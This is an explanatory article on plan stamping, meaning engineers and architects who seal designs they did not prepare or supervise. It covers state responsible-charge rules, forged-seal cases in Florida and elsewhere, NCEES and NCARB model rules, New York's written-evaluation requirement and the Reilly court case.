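# Plan Stamping: Engineers Who Seal Designs They Did Not Supervise

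## What an engineer's seal certifies and what counts as plan stamping

Plan stamping occurs when an engineer or architect seals a design they neither prepared nor supervised. A seal is the stamp or digital mark a licensed professional uses to take responsibility for a document. In most of the United States and Canada, a design that affects public safety needs a seal before it may be built, and the law lets professionals seal only work they did themselves or supervised. An engineer who seals a stranger's finished drawings for a fee breaks that rule even if the drawings are correct. Software that generates designs has made the rule more important, because one engineer can now receive far more finished drawings than a drafting office could send.

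### Licences and licensing boards

Each US state and territory has a public licensing board that decides who may practise engineering and disciplines those who break the rules. Canadian provinces have equivalent bodies. Architects hold a separate licence under their own rules, often with their own board. The American engineering boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the licensing examinations and publishes a template statute, the *Model Law* (2023). The template has no legal force until a legislature adopts it. States vary the details, but a majority of the boards have voted to treat it as their common standard.

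Under the template, an applicant for a licence normally needs an engineering degree, passes in two exams, four years of progressively harder engineering work after the degree, and five references. The new licensee may then obtain a seal, which shows the state, the engineer's name, the licence number and the words "professional engineer".

The governor appoints the board. Its members are engineers and surveyors, each with at least five years in charge of projects, and members of the public who have never held a licence. Anyone may file a complaint. The board can demand records, summon witnesses, suspend or revoke a licence, and fine people with or without one. Boards are small operations. In Florida, the panel that decides which complaints to prosecute usually considers 12 to 20 cases at a meeting and receives 3,000 to 6,000 pages of material beforehand, according to February minutes of the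 Florida Board of Professional Engineers (2026). Boards can also expire if legislators don't extend them. Alaska's was due to expire on July 1, 2026; the governor vetoed the bill extending it on June 18, and the legislature overrode the veto the next day, according to Elizabeth Beckett, the council's president, in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026).

### How a house plan reaches a permit

State law and the local building code determine which documents need a seal. Drawings, specifications, calculations and engineering reports for bridges, schools and apartment blocks nearly always do. But many states let an unlicensed drafter draw an ordinary wood-framed house, and the building department asks for an engineer only where part of the house goes beyond the standard construction the code describes.

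Suppose a drafter prepares plans for a two-storey house with a bedroom over the garage. Most of the framing follows tables in the code, which give a lumber size for each common span. The beam over the garage door is longer than the tables allow, so the drafter calls an engineer to calculate its size. She works out the load from the floor and roof, chooses a beam and the posts under it, finds that one footing is too small, tells the drafter what to change, and reviews the corrected sheets. Then she seals the structural drawings. She is now the engineer of record, the person whose seal is on the final documents and who is responsible for them.

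The owner files the drawings with the city's building department. A plans reviewer compares them with the code, perhaps sends back questions, and approves a permit. The builder orders materials from the approved sheets, and inspectors visit as the house goes up.

Few of these people will repeat the engineer's calculation. A plans reviewer with a stack of applications may check a beam here and there. Inspectors mostly check whether the builder followed the drawings. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers discussed this division of work in February 2026, in a case about special inspectors, the engineers who check construction on certain larger buildings. The board recorded testimony from John Pistorino, a member who had chaired the state committee behind the special inspector legislation, that the inspector's job was to compare the contractor's work with the design and had never included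 inspecting the design itself. A beam that was designed too weak would pass such an inspection if it was installed as drawn.

A lender advances money on a house because the city permitted it. A buyer ten years later sees only painted drywall. Neither can easily check whether the beam behind it is strong enough, so both depend on someone having worked that out. The seal identifies an engineer whom they can look up and whose licence the board can take away.

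### Sealing for a flat fee

Now suppose the drafter sells house plans online to buyers in many towns whose building departments want an engineer's seal. He designs everything himself, including the long beams. He emails each finished set to an engineer, who charges a flat fee per set, adds a seal and sends it back the same afternoon. The engineer asks no questions and takes no part in any design decision. This is the clearest case of plan stamping. The case is harder when the engineer carefully studies the finished drawings before sealing them, and states have differed in how they treat this.

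The two arrangements could produce identical drawings. A seal shows the engineer's name, state and license number, but not how the engineer came to apply it, so a plans reviewer comparing the two sets could not tell which arrangement produced which.

Section 5582.1 of the California Business and Professions Code, *Affixing signature to plans not prepared by licensee*, makes architects subject to discipline for signing plans that have "not been prepared by him or her, or under his or her responsible control". Responsible control is the architects' counterpart of responsible charge, which NCEES defines for engineers as "direct control and personal supervision" of the work, though how much contact that takes has long been disputed. The board can discipline an architect for the signature alone, even if the plans contain no error and no one is harmed. A further clause covers architects who let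 another person use their name to evade the licensing law. The engineers' template similarly forbids both applying one's seal to such documents and "permitting" it to go on them, which covers an engineer who leaves the stamp with a drafter.

People often confuse plan stamping with separate kinds of misconduct, such as negligence. Negligence concerns the quality of the engineering. If the engineer in the first example had calculated the garage beam herself and got the load wrong, she would have supervised the work as the law requires but done it badly. An engineer can commit plan stamping even if the beam is the right size.

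Working outside one's competence is a different fault. Many states issue one general engineering licence, so a highway engineer and a structural engineer can hold the same credential, and each has a duty to turn down work he or she does not understand. An engineer can breach this duty even by sealing a design that he or she personally drew. In practice, the fault overlaps with negligence. In February 2026 the Florida Board of Professional Engineers settled a negligence case by fining an engineer $1,000 and, to address his competence, barring him from fire alarm design until he passes the national fire protection examination.

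In the flat-fee example, the drafter may have practised without a licence, because sizing the beams is engineering. Unlicensed practice is a first-degree misdemeanour in Florida, according to an analysis by the Florida Senate (2026). The template also makes it an offence to help another person break the licensing law, so the engineer who sealed the plans may have committed a further violation, and both could be brought before the board.

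### Forged and stolen seals

Most people picture forgery when they hear of a false seal, and the boards have recently given it much of their attention. Forgery differs from plan stamping in that the engineer whose name is on the document did not agree to put it there.

The largest recent case comes from Florida. In 2025 the state board filed a 724-count complaint against Enrique Fernandez Jr., whose father, a licensed engineer, had died in 2018. The board alleges that the son kept using his father's signature and seal to approve building inspections, renewed his father's credentials and changed the contact details to his own, according to *Florida Board* in the construction trade magazine ENR. The projects included a nine-storey apartment building in Miami Beach and the Pier 66 redevelopment in Fort Lauderdale. The board learned of it only when somebody noticed irregularities in the inspection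 reports and complained about the father.

Fernandez denies the allegations. "They have the wrong Enrique Fernandez," he told Local 10 News (*Unlicensed engineer faces millions in fines after Local 10 investigation*, 2025), which had exposed the case the previous November. His lawyer told the Florida Board of Professional Engineers that Fernandez had never been properly served and that the signatures were not his. In February 2026 the board ruled that he had lost the right to contest the facts by failing to answer in time, and it adopted the complaint's allegations as its findings. The evidence has not yet been tested at a hearing. The board's panel had recommended a fine of $3,620,000, or $5,000 for each count, but the board postponed its decision on the penalty to its June meeting.

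Engineers who re-inspected the buildings found no safety hazards. The inspections had covered plumbing, electrical and mechanical systems, but no structural work. This finding is poor evidence about the value of the seals because, if the allegations are true, the contractors did sound work and would have done so whoever signed the reports.

Other Florida cases involved similar conduct on a smaller scale. In *Final Order Cesar Jofre* (2024), the Florida Board of Professional Engineers fined a man $75,000 on 15 counts of using the seals of two dead engineers. The board's *Final Order James E. Taylor* (2026) imposed a $5,000 fine over a living engineer's forged seal on interior alteration plans filed with the city of Palm Bay. In both cases the board charged the forger with practising without a licence, and it also charged Jofre with presenting another person's licence as his own.

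Some forged seals now come from freelancers hired online. The Maryland State Board for Professional Engineers, in *Illegal Use of Seals and Registration Numbers*, reports that misuse of seals used to be rare and local but has risen sharply in recent years. It names Fiverr and Upwork, websites where customers hire freelancers from anywhere in the world. In one case, a freelancer traced to Bangladesh had misused the seals of three engineers. In another, the supposed Maryland engineer was living in Ukraine. The Alabama Board of Licensure for Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors issued a similar alert about impersonators, *Verify Professional Engineer Credentials to Avoid Online Scams* (2025). Neither board gives figures, so the size of the increase is hard to judge.

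*Protect the Public & Be Aware*, from Oregon's board, OSBEELS, describes how such a forgery is usually discovered. A customer hires a cheap "engineer" online, receives stamped plans and files them for a permit. The plans reviewer notices a mistake in the drawings, or a wrong expiry date on the stamp, and contacts the engineer named on it, who has never heard of the project. By then the freelancer has usually deleted the account, and the customer has paid for useless plans.

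Everything in that sequence depends on the reviewer noticing a slip. If no one does, a forger can practise for years. In *Engineering Forgeries*, Rick Huett, executive director of the Alabama board, tells of a man who came to the board's office because he was having trouble renewing his licence. The man had never had one. His wall certificate was fake, and he had been working as an engineer for 15 years.

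Telephoning the engineer is a good test for forgery, but it does not detect plan stamping. The engineer in the flat-fee example would truthfully confirm that the seal is hers. Most of the proposed remedies have the same limitation. Maryland, for example, recommends digital signatures, which prove who signed a file and that nobody has altered it since, but a plan stamper can use one as easily as anyone else.

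One of Huett's cases is close to plan stamping. The owner of a metal-building company hired engineers to design and seal individual buildings, properly as far as anyone knows. He then copied the engineering information from those plans onto many other designs. Engineers from four states testified that he had forged their seals, and he eventually pleaded guilty. If the engineers had agreed to the copying for a fee per building, the offence would have been plan stamping, and customers would still have received the same sheets with no more engineering behind them.

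The national council has begun to respond to forgery. Its chief executive, Davy McDowell, told a meeting in March 2026 that it had set up a Fraudulent Seals Working Group, which NCEES's *Minutes of the Participating Organizations Liaison Council* (2026) mentions in one sentence. In August he listed the "growing issue of fraudulent seals and documents" among NCEES's remaining work. The council cannot discipline anyone itself, so the state boards will have to carry out whatever the group proposes.

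In August 2025, the Florida Board of Professional Engineers (2025) discussed forged credentials, and its lawyer said that state attorneys rarely prosecute such cases because they concentrate on violent crime. Dylan Albergo, a board member, proposed a voluntary system that would let engineers spot forgeries by showing them where their credentials had appeared on filed documents. A complete register of this kind might also help address plan stamping. It would show how many designs each engineer seals in a year (the "volume per seal"), making an engineer with thousands of entries easy to find.

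### Whether an unsupervised seal carries information

A seal is evidence that a design is sound if engineers are more likely to seal sound designs than unsound ones. In a hypothetical set of 100 house plans, 10 have a dangerous flaw. If an engineer rejects 8 of the flawed plans and seals the other 92 plans, about 2 percent of the sealed plans are dangerous. If a second engineer seals all 100, 10 percent are dangerous, the same share as before. A buyer can learn whom to sue from the second engineer's seal, but not whether the plan is safe.

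Real plan stampers may fall somewhere between these two. An engineer with a licence to lose has a reason to glance at the drawings and send back the alarming ones. A trained person's glance has some value, but less as the number of designs grows. In a year of 1,800 working hours, an engineer who seals 90 designs can spend 20 hours on each, while one who seals 3,600 can spend only half an hour. Engineers also have an incentive to seal more designs, since every extra seal brings another fee while they still have only one licence to lose.

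Drafting labour used to limit the scale of plan stamping, because somebody had to draw every plan that an engineer stamped. AI systems that generate designs loosen that limit. This raises the questions of whether a seal still carries information when the engineer did not direct the work, and whether the answer changes as each engineer seals more plans.

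## What "responsible charge" requires of the person who seals

The NCEES *Model Law* defines responsible charge as "direct control and personal supervision". This rules out the flat-fee arrangement but leaves open how much control is enough. If a junior engineer sizes 200 beams for a hospital, her supervisor might check every beam, check the ten that carry the most load, or approve her method and trust her arithmetic. A lawyer could call any of these direct control. Similarly, "personal" supervision could mean sitting at the next desk or reading a weekly email.

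NCEES's *Model Rules* (2023), a companion set of regulations that boards can adopt, narrows the phrase with four conditions:

- The client must ask the engineer, or someone in the engineer's firm, for the work directly.
- The engineer must supervise its preparation and contribute to it before it is complete.
- The engineer must review the final documents.
- The engineer must have the authority to make any necessary changes, and must make them.

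An engineer has to meet all four conditions and document having done so, "whether the work is being performed remotely or locally". The mail-order house plans fail the first condition, because the buyer ordered them from the drafter, and they also fail the second.

These conditions describe kinds of involvement but don't specify how much is required, so one comment on one sheet might count as a contribution. NCEES does not seem close to settling how much is enough. *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (NCEES, 2026) lists 13 amendments that the committee responsible for drafting NCEES's model texts proposed for the August meeting. They cover matters such as applicants' experience, examinations and continuing education, and none addresses responsible charge.

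The states have written their own definitions of responsible charge. Most combine some of these five elements: authority over the engineering decisions, involvement while the work is under way, knowledge of the people doing it, the ability to answer questions about it, and records.

### Florida's test

Florida's rule 61G15-18.011 is unusual in giving boards and engineers an actual test for responsible charge. The current text is in *61G15, F.A.C* (2026), the Florida Board of Professional Engineers' compilation of its rules as of July 6, 2026. It defines responsible charge as the degree of control an engineer must keep over engineering decisions, whether the engineer makes them or supervises the person who does. Hours spent and sheets drawn therefore matter only indirectly, as signs of that control.

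The only decisions that count are those that could endanger the public's health, safety or welfare. The rule gives four examples: choosing and comparing design alternatives; selecting design standards, methods and materials; selecting ways to test materials or finished works; and developing operating and maintenance procedures. For the beam over the garage door, the assumed load and the choice between steel and laminated timber would count, but the layout of the sheet would not.

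For each such decision, the engineer of record must consider the alternatives and either make the decision personally or review and approve someone else's proposal before anyone implements it. The engineer must also judge whether a recommendation is valid, and whether the person making it is qualified, before it goes into the work. This second requirement makes it difficult for an engineer who first saw the drawings when they were finished to argue that nobody had implemented anything yet because construction had not begun.

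The engineer can be elsewhere if they are available "in a reasonable period of time" by email, video, telephone, computer network or fax. Florida has allowed this since at least 2004, when the same wording appeared in the Florida Administrative Code's *Definitions*.

Florida's present rule includes a requirement about standard details that was not in the 2004 text. Standard details are ready-made drawings of recurring parts, such as a guardrail post or a joint between a beam and a column. Engineers routinely copy them from the state transportation department or from design manuals that the profession regards as authoritative. The engineer of record must approve each detail and analyse it enough to be sure that using it in the project is acceptable practice. The engineer did not supervise whoever drew the detail, so Florida accepts some outside work in a sealed design. But the clause covers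 details that an agency has prescribed or the profession has already vetted, which is much less than a complete design from a stranger.

The test itself comes next. To evaluate whether someone really was the engineer of record, the board must consider four things.

The first test of responsible charge is whether the engineer can answer questions about the design decisions in enough detail to leave "little doubt" about both competence and involvement. The questions might concern the design criteria, the applicable codes, the method of analysis, the choice of materials or the cost of other solutions. The engineer only has to show that he or she made the decisions and knew enough to make them, not defend them as if under cross-examination. The engineer should also be able to explain how far his or her control extended and how he or she exercised it.

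Second, the engineer must be completely in charge of the engineering and satisfied with it. Third, the engineer must be able to review the design at any time during its development and be available to exercise judgement on it. Fourth, the engineer must personally know the technical abilities of the people doing the work and be satisfied that those abilities are sufficient.

If an investigator asks the engineer who designed the garage beam the first kind of question, she can explain that steel would have been shallower, that the owner did not want to pay for it, and that the deeper timber beam forced her to enlarge a footing. The flat-fee engineer could read the drawings the night before and recite the beam's size and load. He would find it harder to describe the alternatives, because he was not there when the drafter rejected them. Still, a clever engineer could work out many of them in an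 evening, so questioning is better at showing that an engineer does not understand a design than that he was absent while it was made. The fourth part is harder to prepare for, because an engineer who has never dealt with the drafter cannot easily say what the drafter is good at. The rule refers to "technical personnel", and boards now have to work out what that phrase means for an AI system.

Florida also separates responsible charge from rank. Within a hierarchy, only those who exercise independent engineering judgement are in responsible charge, each for their own part of the work. A manager does not gain responsible charge of designs by running a department of engineers, hiring them or approving their budgets.

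### How other states differ

Under the Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge*, an engineer shows supervision and control by "performing substantially the following": setting the method of the work, setting quality controls, communicating with clients, reviewing designs or calculations, correcting errors and omissions, and making changes to documents. (A seventh act applies only to land surveyors.) This test has a practical advantage over Florida's because such acts tend to leave evidence, such as emails and marked-up sheets. Its weak point is the word "substantially". An engineer who received a finished design could perform four of the six acts by talking to the client and then reviewing, correcting and changing the drawings, and the rule does not specify whether four are enough.

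New Jersey puts more weight on proof of supervision. The New Jersey Administrative Code's *Professional engineers* requires "regular and effective supervision" through personal direction and quality control, and requires the engineer to keep whatever records are reasonably necessary to establish it. An engineer who supervises well but keeps no records has therefore broken the rule. Under the same provision, supervision is inadequate if the engineer does not personally inspect subordinates' work where that is necessary, gives plans a "limited, cursory, or perfunctory review" in place of real direction, or is unavailable when circumstances call for personal attention.

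North Carolina changed its rule on May 1, 2024, after many years of discussion, according to *Board Amends Rule Expanding Scope of Responsible Charge*, by the board's lawyer, Tripp. Until then, an engineer could be in responsible charge only of his or her own employees. The old rule, .0701, required the engineer or an employee to handle all client contact, and it included financial control and staff training among the engineer's duties. Employment served as a poor substitute for supervision, since an employer can train, direct and dismiss people, but a firm could also hire drafters and then ignore them.

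The amended rule drops the word "employee", so an engineer may now supervise a subcontractor, but it requires more of the engineer. The engineer must have full professional knowledge of the work and control over it, use the authority to change or reject it throughout its development, personally know its scope and special requirements, and be able to answer questions about it. The engineer also bears the burden of demonstrating all this with calculations, drawings and other records. Tripp warns that hiring people without supervising them no longer satisfies the rule.

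He also endorses a list of ten questions that Stacey Smith, a former board member, published in 2016. They include whether the engineer was involved from start to finish, spent enough time to understand the details, and knew the abilities of the people doing the work. Another is whether the engineer trained those people, which made sense when they were all employees but fits subcontractors badly, because someone else has usually trained them.

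The table shows which of the five elements appear in each rule. A dash means the rule does not mention the element, though a board might still ask about it.

| Rule | Authority over decisions | Involvement during the work | Knowledge of staff | Answering questions | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCEES model rules | Must make necessary changes | Must contribute before completion | – | – | Must document each condition |
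| Florida | Makes or approves safety decisions | Must be able to review at any time | Required | Required | – |
| Oregon | Sets methods, makes changes | Implied by setting methods | – | – | – |
| New Jersey | Personal direction | Regular supervision | – | – | Required |
| North Carolina | Can change or reject work | Throughout development | In the ten questions only | Required | Required |

### Responsible control of architects

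The National Council of Architectural Registration Boards (NCARB), the national body for architects' boards, also publishes a model law. The model law used to require "control over and detailed professional knowledge of" a project's development, to the degree that architects ordinarily exercise. An older version of NCARB's *Rules of Conduct*, reproduced by Wyoming, required that knowledge while the documents were being prepared.

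In 2022 the member boards voted 53 to 1 for a new term and definition. Responsible control now means responsibility for exercising "ultimate authority" over the design and technical decisions, together with the "knowledge and ability to oversee, delegate, and integrate" them. The definition no longer requires detailed knowledge of the project. An architect who delegates most of the work to consultants but makes the final decisions meets the new definition more easily than the old one.

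Mississippi's board soon objected, arguing in NCARB's *Resolutions to be Acted Upon* (2023) that "oversee", "delegate" and "integrate" were so ambiguous that boards would struggle to enforce the rule and architects would not know whether they were complying. It proposed an optional footnote with three firmer requirements: direct contact between the client and the architect or the architect's employee, involvement before the documents are complete, and review of the final version. Reviewing work by people the architect did not employ would not be enough on its own. Mississippi, Louisiana, Missouri and Tennessee already had some or all of these criteria, which closely resemble the engineers' model rules.

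NCARB's directors opposed the footnote 14 to 0. They said that it would undo the flexibility members had just approved and that most states did not work this way. They also pointed out that it would make the model law inconsistent. The law also uses "responsible control" to decide when an unlicensed person may help with a design. If only the sealing rule became stricter, an assistant could legally do work that the architect was forbidden to seal.

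The directors' complaint about drafting is good, but changing the definition could resolve it, as their own lawyers suggested. The complaint doesn't answer Mississippi's main point. To discipline an architect, a board must prove that something was absent, and it is easier to prove that the architect never spoke to the client than that he or she lacked ultimate authority.

### A principal with forty staff

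A hypothetical firm has one principal (a senior owner) and forty staff. The principal seals everything. He hired most of the staff, meets the clients, and reviews each set of drawings before it leaves the office.

In *Responsible Charge an Essential Concept for Design Professionals*, the engineer Kevin O'Beirne (2024) recalls an architecture principal who wrote online that he sealed five to ten projects every week. O'Beirne doubts that one person could properly take charge of so many. In a 40-hour week, that pace would leave four to eight hours for each project, even if the principal did nothing else.

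Responsible charge depends on the principal's authority over decisions, not the size of his staff. Minnesota's definition of a direct supervisor, which the Wisconsin A-E Board quoted when drafting its own supervision rule, covers someone who directs other licensed professionals, unlicensed ones, technicians and clerical workers. A principal might also know forty people's abilities quite well after ten years. He has a fair claim to responsible charge if he approved the structural system, the loads and the unusual connections as each project went along, but not if his staff settled these things and he saw them in the final review.

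Suppose that eight of the forty are licensed engineers who run the projects. In Florida, they would then be exercising most of the independent judgement, so most of the seals should be theirs. The state's disciplinary rules make it misconduct to seal the documents for an entire project unless the engineer in charge of each design segment has sealed that segment. The engineers' model rules likewise let one engineer coordinate a whole project if others seal their own parts. Oregon might be more lenient with the principal, who set the office's methods and quality controls, talked to clients, and corrected drawings. New Jersey's board would want to see his records. O'Beirne notes that a firm's time sheets can become evidence, and a sheet showing 20 minutes of review would be hard to justify.

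### An overseas drafting office supervised by video

An engineer in Tampa uses a drafting office in Manila. She sets the design criteria, meets the drafters by video every morning, marks up their sheets on a shared screen and approves each change in beam size. She has worked with the same six people for four years.

In Florida, the engineer's distance from her drafters in Manila matters little. She makes or approves the decisions, is available within a reasonable time, and knows what her drafters can do. The last requirement would decide a closer case. If the Manila company assigned different drafters every week and she never learned what they could do, she could hold the same video meetings and still fail Florida's test.

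Until May 2024, whether an engineer in North Carolina could take responsible charge of a company's drafters depended on her contract with the company. She could not do so if the drafters worked for someone else, however closely she supervised them. Now she can, if she keeps records that prove her supervision.

Other states regulate the office itself. An Alabama firm must have a resident licensed engineer in direct control at each separate office where it offers or performs engineering, according to Alabama BELS's *The Standard Issue 21* (2025), the state board's newsletter. Whether such a rule would cover the Manila office depends largely on the work done there. O'Beirne says that purely computer-aided drafting is generally not the practice of engineering, so an office that only draws what the engineer has designed may be exempt, but one whose staff choose beam sizes probably isn't. Iowa's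 rule for architects also requires a resident architect in each office, though for remote work it accepts one who is "immediately available" throughout (Iowa Legislature, 2024). That is stricter than Florida's reasonable period, especially when the drafters work during the architect's night.

The Manila company may instead find the American client, agree the price and then hire the engineer to supervise and seal. The video meetings may look the same, but the engineer fails the first of the four conditions in the NCEES rules because the client made its request to the drafting company. The condition matters because an engineer whom the drafting company hired, and can replace, may find it awkward to reject the company's work and stop the job.

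### An engineer who never opened the calculations

Suppose an engineer sets the loads, building code, materials and method of analysis for a three-storey office building. An experienced assistant then does the calculations without her involvement. She looks over the final drawings, thinks the beams look about right, and seals the drawings without opening the calculation file.

She has a better case than the flat-fee engineer. She selected the standards, methods and materials herself, which is among the decisions Florida reserves for the engineer of record, and she could answer questions about the criteria and the code. She would have trouble if an investigator asked about a particular beam, such as why it had so little spare capacity. A wrongly sized beam can endanger people, so Florida would expect her to have reviewed and approved the beam sizes, and a glance at the drawings is weak evidence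 that she did. Her knowledge of the assistant's ability helps her case, but under Florida's rule it is one consideration among others and would not replace the review.

New Jersey's rule would apply to her more directly, since under it an engineer is at fault for failing to review subordinates' work personally where that is necessary. Virginia's rule, as O'Beirne quotes it, is stricter still and requires "critical examination and evaluation" of an employee's or subcontractor's work both during and after preparation. She did not review the calculations this way at either stage.

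In Oregon, an engineer who sealed the plans after reviewing them but not the calculations might have a defense. The relevant act there is reviewing "designs, calculations, plans, surveys or maps", and she could argue from the "or" that reviewing the plans was enough. An architect in the same position, in a state with NCARB's 2022 definition, could say that she had kept ultimate authority and delegated the calculations. The engineer's argument would be weaker if the firm also filed the calculations with the city, because the NCEES rules require an engineer to seal final calculations that go to a client or a public agency. She would then be certifying a document she had never read.

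### What limits the number of seals

The sealing provisions of the NCEES model rules do not limit how many designs an engineer may seal, and neither do the definitions and supervision rules of Florida, Oregon, New Jersey and North Carolina. They all require the engineer to properly direct each sealed design, whether the engineer seals one a year or 500.

The time each duty takes limits how many designs an engineer can lawfully seal. Suppose a house design contains 12 decisions that affect safety, and the engineer needs ten minutes to consider each, or two hours in all. Reviewing the final sheets takes another hour, and the client and the records take one more. At four hours per house, an engineer who works 1,800 hours a year could lawfully seal about 450 such houses. These figures are invented, and the real total depends on the work each design requires. A builder who repeats one floor plan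 presents few new decisions after the first house, so the engineer can go faster. A hospital may require thousands of decisions. A fixed cap would be hard to write, since 100 designs a year might be far too low for patio covers and far too high for hospitals.

In Florida and North Carolina, the engineer must be able to answer questions about the work, perhaps long after it is done, so what the engineer can remember also limits how much work they can seal. North Carolina used to let engineers supervise only employees, so increasing output meant paying and training more people. The 2024 amendment removed that restriction and relies on supervision and record-keeping to limit output instead.

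All of these limits initially depend on the engineer's honesty. The rules apply to each project separately, and a board examining one complaint sees only that project's file. An engineer can make that file look respectable without revealing that she sealed 3,000 other designs in the same year. If the board learns the total, it can divide her working hours by it and ask whether she had time to do what the rule requires.

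## Whether reviewing a finished design can justify a seal

An engineer who receives a stranger's finished house plans might spend two days recalculating the beams, visit the lot, enlarge a footing and write down everything she checked. All of this is still after-the-fact review, because she had no part in the design while the drafter was making it. American states disagree about whether she may then seal the plans. Some forbid it because they hold that checking a design at the end is no substitute for directing it. Others allow it if her review is thorough and, in New York, documented.

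### The strict answer

The National Society of Professional Engineers, a membership association, takes the strict view that an engineer who reviews others' finished drawings without having been involved in the design is not in responsible charge. Its position statement on responsible charge requires the engineer to be active in the work "from conception to completion", and either to make the engineering decisions or to supervise and control whoever makes them.

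NSPE cannot suspend a licence, but some licensing boards have made the strict answer binding. Iowa's rule for architects adopts NCARB's 2018 rules of conduct by reference. Under it, reviewing or correcting other people's finished documents does not count as responsible charge, because the reviewer had neither control over the documents nor detailed knowledge of them throughout their preparation. An older NCARB model rule had the same exclusion but made an exception for prototypical buildings, meaning standard designs intended for repeated use. An architect could seal another architect's standard design after reviewing it and integrating it into her own documents.

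NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which publishes opinions on anonymous cases, has changed its position on how much checking a seal requires. In its 1986 opinion *Signing and Sealing Plans Not Prepared by Engineer*, the board considered the chief engineer of a large firm who had too many projects to check each one in detail. He helped set the concept and requirements, reviewed progress and answered technical questions, then sealed the plans because he trusted the people he had hired. The board found this unethical. Many engineers objected that his conduct was normal practice, and in 1990 the board softened its opinion, holding that he could seal plans he had not prepared if he checked and reviewed them "in some detail".

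The 1990 opinion also requires the engineer to direct and control the work, although that sentence, read alone, seems to permit after-the-fact review. The chief engineer had directed his projects from the start but had not checked them in detail. An outside reviewer can make that check but arrives too late to direct the work.

The later opinions mostly turn on who made the decisions:

- In NSPE's *Signing and Sealing of Documents*, a contractor asked an experienced fire protection engineer to review and seal a finished sprinkler layout. The panel advised the engineer to decline and offer to begin the design himself, after which the contractor could prepare the layout from it.
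- In NSPE's *Signing and Sealing*, a client wanted an engineer to seal an alarm manufacturer's drawings along with his own drawings of the connections to the building. The manufacturer had changed its drawings at the engineer's request, but he had no control over how. The panel concluded that he should seal only his own.
- In NSPE's *Responsible Charge and Sealing Drawings*, a firm drew all the plans for repairing a public agency's underground utility lines, but the agency's staff had chosen the repair method for each segment. The panel found that the firm's engineer could not seal them, because the firm had done the drafting and the agency had done the design.

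The alarm opinion also describes an earlier case in which a utility company moved an engineer to another department. A technician he had supervised kept bringing him plans for small buildings. The panel allowed him to seal them because he still directed the technician's daily work, regardless of the company's organisation chart.

NSPE's *Signing & Sealing Another Engineer's Plan* does not decide whether a careful review can justify a seal. In that case, the buyer of a building site asked an engineer to review and re-seal plans by a colleague whom the previous owner had never paid. The panel found this unethical because the second engineer had neither obtained the first one's consent nor paid him. In NSPE's *Equipment Design Certification*, the panel acknowledged that some state boards let engineers seal documents they have "critically examined and evaluated".

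### New York's written evaluation

New York has the most detailed version of the permissive answer. Its regulation, 8 NYCRR 29.3(a)(3), covers engineers, architects, landscape architects, land surveyors and geologists. These licensees commit misconduct if they seal documents without either performing or thoroughly reviewing the professional services behind them.

A thorough review is not enough by itself. If neither the licensee nor an employee under the licensee's direct supervision prepared the documents, the licensee must also write a "thorough written evaluation". It has to address the professional services that the documents represent, including the drawings, specifications, reports, design calculations, and references to codes and standards. It must clearly identify:

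- the project and the documents
- where the documents came from
- the person or organisation for whom the licensee made the evaluation
- the date of the evaluation

The licensee must sign and seal the evaluation as well as the plans, and keep it for at least six years.

The rule does not expressly limit who may have prepared the documents, but it does not legalise unlicensed practice. The New York State Education Department's guideline *Professional Seals and Signatures* gives examples of designs that might be appropriate for an engineer to review and seal, including plans an owner drew for their own building, house plans a buyer ordered by mail from another state, restaurant designs a chain supplies to its franchisees, and prefabricated structures. The engineer must adapt house and franchise plans to the site. But if an unauthorised firm has provided engineering services to a client for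 a New York project, the engineer should report the firm.

A New York engineer may therefore be able to seal the mail-order house plans that fail the first of NCEES's four conditions, but she cannot do it quickly by just adding a stamp. She may also become responsible for the entire design, as though she had prepared it herself. If she reviewed only part of it, she should note that on the documents.

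A companion guideline for architects, the New York State Education Department's *Sealing and Signing of Work Prepared by Others*, also covers work by an architect who has died or become incapacitated, and houses of up to 1,500 square feet where the local authority requires a seal. Its checklist for the evaluation runs from the site plan and foundations to the plumbing and wiring. The evaluation should also address the structural, plumbing and energy analyses, both those supplied with the plans and those the reviewer added. Building officials may ask to see the evaluation. Neither the rule nor the guidelines specify how many of the original calculations a reviewer must repeat.

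### Matter of Reilly

A court considered the rule in 1998. Thomas Reilly, a licensed engineer, had reviewed and sealed another person's renovation plans for a building in Huntington, on Long Island. According to FindLaw's *Reilly v. Board of Regents*, he sealed two sets of drawings, dated April 20 and June 3, 1991, but admitted preparing only one evaluation. It was dated April 13, a week before the earlier set, lacked his seal, and did not clearly identify the person or organisation he had prepared it for.

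A hearing panel heard evidence from Reilly and an architect who appeared for the state's disciplinary office. It found that Reilly should have kept an evaluation for each set of drawings and that the one he had was deficient. It recommended a $1,000 fine and a year's probation, during which he would have to take an ethics course. The state's Board of Regents adopted the findings and the penalty, and Reilly went to court.

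He argued that the plans had a limited purpose, which was to have the town reject the permit application so that the applicant could seek a variance (an exemption from the usual requirements) from a state review board. On May 7, 1998, the Appellate Division, a state appeals court, upheld the decision. It said that the panel had considered and rejected this argument, and that nothing on the plans indicated a limited purpose. It also rejected his complaint that the penalty was disproportionate.

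The court asked only whether substantial evidence supported the finding, so engineers can learn little from the case about how deep a review must go. The court mentioned no error in the renovation plans. Reilly lost because one evaluation was missing and the other was defective, and the state could establish both from the documents alone. An engineer who glanced at the plans and then wrote two evaluations that looked complete would have been much harder to catch.

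### Successor engineers in Florida and reviewers in Utah

Other states also let engineers seal work they did not direct, but the rules cover different situations. The table compares four of them.

| Rule | Whose finished work it covers | What the new sealer must do | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 29.3(a)(3) | Anyone's, without legalising unlicensed practice | Review it thoroughly | Sealed evaluation, kept six years |
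| Florida 61G15-27.001 | Work another engineer has already sealed | Rethink and rework the whole design | Full documentation, available on demand |
| NCEES model rules | An unavailable licensee's work, out-of-state sealed plans, and standard plans adapted to a site | Perform all the professional services | Complete design file |
| Utah 58-22-603 | Work by licensed engineers and architects, or by people exempt from licensing | Review it thoroughly and correct it | None in this section |

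Florida's rule applies to successor engineers, who take over another engineer's sealed work and reissue it under a new seal. Under *Procedures for a Successor Professional Engineer Adopting As Their Own the Work* (2019), successors do not have to redraw the plans, but they must have documentation proving that they "rethought and reworked the entire design process", including calculations, site visits and research. They must also notify the original engineer before sealing anything, and replace the original title block, signature and seal.

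An engineer cannot use this rule to adopt an unlicensed drafter's plans, because no engineer has sealed them. The rule also does not apply when an engineer relies on someone else's soil report or land survey to support an original design.

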